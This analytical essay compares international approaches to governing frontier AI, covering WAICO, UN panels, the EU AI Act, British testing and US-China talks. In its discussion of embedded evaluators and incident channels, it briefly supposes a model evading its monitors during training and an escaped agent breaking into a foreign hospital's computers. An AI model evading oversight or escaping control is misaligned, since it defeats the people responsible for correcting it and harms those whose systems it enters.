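Membership of the world organisation for AI cooperation does not seem to require much of a state. None of the three accounts cited here describes a power to inspect a laboratory or stop a model. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) ("Russia becomes a co-founder of the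 world organisation for AI cooperation") says it will help members exchange technology, coordinate their strategies and run joint research and education projects. Kazakhstan's explanation of the agreement, carried in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) ("Kazakhstan becomes a founder of the world organisation for AI cooperation"), adds common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, but "exclusively" for civilian purposes.

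WAICO is poorly placed to deal with frontier risk because no member apart from China has a company that competes with the leading developers, and because it covers only civilian AI, not military AI. If the members agreed on a red line, it would mainly affect Chinese companies. China could use such an agreement to show it was willing to accept limits, but it has not offered to do so.

Graylin and colleagues describe two interpretations of WAICO. In the competitive interpretation, China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary interpretation, WAICO will provide the training, data and computing power that the UN also wants developing countries to have. Graylin thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intentions and the complementary one is right about what WAICO will do. He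 recommends that Western countries become observers instead of boycotting it.

The two readings are compatible, since training officials to use Chinese models can both help their countries and spread Chinese standards. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also in DigiChina's forum, calls WAICO a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations were not particularly successful, and wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that this one is gaining ground.

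### Why Beijing prefers the United Nations

Chinese officials describe the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and WAICO as a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). They publicly argue that because AI will affect every country, it is only fair that every country has a say. Guterres made the same case in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

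China also has more practical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share its complaints about unequal access to technology. In 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. In the G7, by contrast, the United States and its allies can agree on principles without China. The UN usually works by persuasion, so it is also unlikely to impose inspections that Beijing does not want.

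These advantages are also reasons for doubt, because a forum in which nobody can impose inspections on China cannot impose them on the United States either. Washington has in any case rejected the idea. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

Beijing has attended smaller meetings when invited. In November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced his Initiative, a Chinese vice minister attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the summit's declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

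China gave up little by signing, because the declaration created no duties, and signing confirmed its place among the leading AI powers. Staying away would have let others define the danger. A former Biden administration official gave ChinaTalk a similar explanation for why Beijing later agreed to talk to Washington about AI. The official said that after an initial "cold shoulder", the Chinese realised that the world expected leadership from the two most powerful countries and that they had little to lose.

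At Bletchley, China accepted a shared description of AI's dangers but was not part of the second-day agreement, in which a smaller group of governments and companies supported testing new models before release.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI in August 2025. China had supported both in its Action Plan the month before. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report but do not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy with companies, scientists and other groups.

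This division of labour resembles the one in climate policy, where scientists assess the evidence and governments negotiate separately. Governments cannot easily rewrite the findings to suit a deal, but they can ignore them. The panel cannot test models that companies keep private, so it depends on what developers choose to publish.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin reports that participants had sent in more than 1,500 submissions, and that most non-government groups ranked safety first while governments gave priority to building capacity. Guterres proposed a fund for skills, data and affordable computing power. Putting capacity first is understandable for a government whose universities cannot afford to train a model, but it suggests that preventing loss of control will not be the top priority if all countries set the agenda together.

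Some experts want the UN to do much more. In November 2025 a World Internet Conference group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models. According to AI Safety in China, the group proposed a UN-centred system with shared testing tools, early warning, and emergency protocols for suspending dangerous experiments and halting a model's use. These protocols would work only if someone had the authority to activate them and the company complied. If the model were American, the UN could do little without the US government's agreement.

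A more modest idea is an international standard for AI safety tests, based on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Graylin writes that several people in Shanghai supported this without being asked, and he considers it the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he found. The IAEA comparison works better for standards than for inspection, because an AI model is much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

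### European law, British tests and American promises

The European Union has the most detailed binding rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must:

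1. notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it;
2. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
3. assess and reduce systemic risks;
4. report serious incidents;
5. protect the model against theft and attack.

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

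The law can also affect Chinese companies without any agreement with Beijing. ChinaTalk estimates that training the largest released Chinese model took about twice as many calculations as the European threshold. The duties apply if its developer offers it in Europe, even if the weights are open. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office would be harder. China's draft export rules set a threshold ten times higher than the European one, but it applies to export licences rather than safety tests.

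Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, since a small model trained for biology might be riskier than a large one trained for conversation. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

Britain built a testing body before passing a law. Companies voluntarily let its AI Security Institute examine their models, often before release. The institute can find problems that a developer missed, but it cannot forbid a launch, and the developer decides how to respond.

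In the United States, the leading companies write their own frontier safety frameworks and set the thresholds in them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. But the state does not set the thresholds, so a company can still weaken a promise by revising its framework, as Anthropic did in February with its promise to pause.

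Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators, from September 2026, would address another weakness, which is that outsiders who visit for two weeks before a launch see only a finished model. Evaluators with permanent access might notice during training that a model had begun to evade its monitors. But the company chooses whether to admit them and could presumably end the arrangement.

| Approach | Who sets thresholds | Who tests | What is binding | How it treats extinction risk | Scientists' role |
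|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Regulators and standards bodies, with few fixed limits for frontier dangers | Companies and outside testers, with a CAC review before launch | Registration and content rules; frontier guidance is voluntary | Mentioned in guidance, but not a condition of release | Advise ministries and help draft standards |
| European Union | Lawmakers set a computing threshold; companies set levels of acceptable risk | Companies, often with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Duties for general-purpose models, backed by fines | Covered mainly through loss of control | An expert panel can formally alert the Commission |
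| Britain | Nobody by law | A government institute, with the companies' consent | No law specific to frontier models | The institute studies loss of control | Work for the government as testers |
| American companies | Each company | The company and outsiders it admits | Mostly promises; California requires a published framework | Frameworks cover catastrophic risks, with varying attention to loss of control | Employees, advisers and invited evaluators |
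| United Nations | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing specific to frontier models | A question for the scientific panel | Summarise evidence for governments |

China and the European Union can both keep a product off their markets, which Britain's institute cannot do. China reviews products only at launch. The EU requires developers to notify it earlier, but its officials still depend largely on the developer's account of training. Embedded evaluators would see more than either regulator but could not stop anything. A government that wanted both early knowledge and the power to act could require companies to admit embedded evaluators who report to the regulator, though none of the systems in the table does this yet.

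Europe and China also differ in how a worried scientist can reach the authorities. The European panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can then investigate. A Chinese academic can send a leader a private memo, which may work faster if the leader agrees. If nothing happens, outsiders will probably never know about the warning.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

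China and the United States have also tried to address AI risks through direct talks. The first official dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it failed to make meaningful progress because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls.

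That November, Biden and Xi nevertheless agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no means of verification. It also set no limits on either country's use of AI in the systems that support that decision, such as those that analyse warnings of an incoming missile. An officer with five minutes to judge a computer's warning may be only formally in control.

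Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed that other nuclear powers join the statement and that China and the United States agree on more detailed controls and red lines, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on 19 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader "race to the top" on safety, in which the two countries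 would "check brakes before setting off".

Four months later, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote that details of the plan were "scant" and trust was low on both sides (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). He recalled that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances or stopped because of unrelated disputes.

The White House summit on 24 September produced a US-China dialogue and an agreement on a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Trump said at the same time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

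The two governments used different names for the dialogue. Axios reported in September that the United States called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. According to Reuters, China said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Zeng Yi uses "superintelligence" only for a future system, but the Trump administration prefers it as a name for AI in general, so the American title does not show that the talks are about extinction. Beijing may have wanted to avoid endorsing the term, or may simply have kept the name it had used since May.

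The difference could affect what officials report. A government that thought the channel was for superintelligence in Zeng's sense might not use it to report an ordinary agent that had broken into foreign computers. The other government might take the silence as a sign of hostile intent.

The governments had planned another exchange by November. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, presented his speech as the launch of a new dialogue, although he was describing the one agreed in September. It is unclear whether a session on AI took place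 in Shenzhen as planned.

### Whether the two powers should go first

These talks are in tension with China's argument for the UN. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and influential foreign policy think tank, wrote in May that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead the world towards an effective system. A day later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Concordia AI summarises both essays.

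A possible compromise is for China and the United States to agree on something small and then open it to others, as Sun suggests for nuclear weapons. They build most of the leading models, so their agreement would quickly cover much of the danger. Other countries would still have to accept definitions they had no part in writing, which is China's own complaint about rules set by the United States and its allies.

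Cai also insists on reciprocity. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports, testing methods and techniques for detecting deepfakes, but says China would not accept a risk assessment system defined by Washington alone. She also does not want safety to become an excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange.

Many American sceptics doubt that Beijing is interested in safety at all. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted before a Trump-Xi summit that China would not negotiate in good faith, and recommended narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. Some evidence supports him, since China used the Geneva talks to complain about these controls. But the distrust is mutual. Chinese participants told Graylin in Shanghai that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises.

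An incident channel needs less trust than a limit on development, because a country that receives a warning can check its own networks. Getting the other country to send a warning is harder, because reporting an escaped model would embarrass the company and government responsible and might reveal how capable their systems are. Governments have also left such channels unused when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

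The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a more encouraging precedent. American and Soviet warships had been manoeuvring dangerously close to one another, and the two navies agreed on signals and rules of conduct while remaining enemies. Graylin heard this example at a session on AGI in Shanghai, where speakers argued that countries can keep different laws as long as they agree on how those laws connect. They proposed a common classification of incidents, a standard report form, and thresholds for urgency.

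### What experts can do and what only governments can do

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and wants cooperation on narrow subjects, including terminology, methods for testing models, and joint or parallel exercises. Academics can prepare all of these without official authority. For example, they could have Chinese and American laboratories run the same test on their own models and compare the results without exchanging model weights.

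Xiao also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An agent from an American laboratory might, for example, get into a Guangzhou hospital's computers. To prepare for such a case, experts from both countries could agree on four levels of severity, with an uncontrolled agent on foreign computers at the highest. They could also require a warning at this level to go out within an hour and explain how to recognise the agent and which systems it is likely to target.

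Officials would have to do the rest. The American government would need the power to make the laboratory report the escape and hand over technical details, some of which might be secret. Someone in Beijing with enough authority would have to answer and decide whether to believe the escape was an accident. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun said the two governments should name the departments responsible, say which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

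Regular meetings that include both groups could also prevent a repeat of Geneva, where each country sent people prepared for a different conversation. But Graylin thinks the United States currently lacks both the right officials to carry out such a technical arrangement and a political coalition to sustain it. The most prominent American spokesman for the dialogue is the treasury secretary, who also negotiates tariffs and farm purchases with China, so a trade dispute could easily hold up the AI talks.

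Verification and red lines both require technical experts and governments. Engineers can design a way to check how much computing power a data centre has used for training, but only a government can let foreign inspectors use it. For red lines, a scientist can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen and recommend the level of risk at which its developer should stop. A government has to decide how much of that risk its people should accept, make companies comply, and persuade other governments to apply the same limit.
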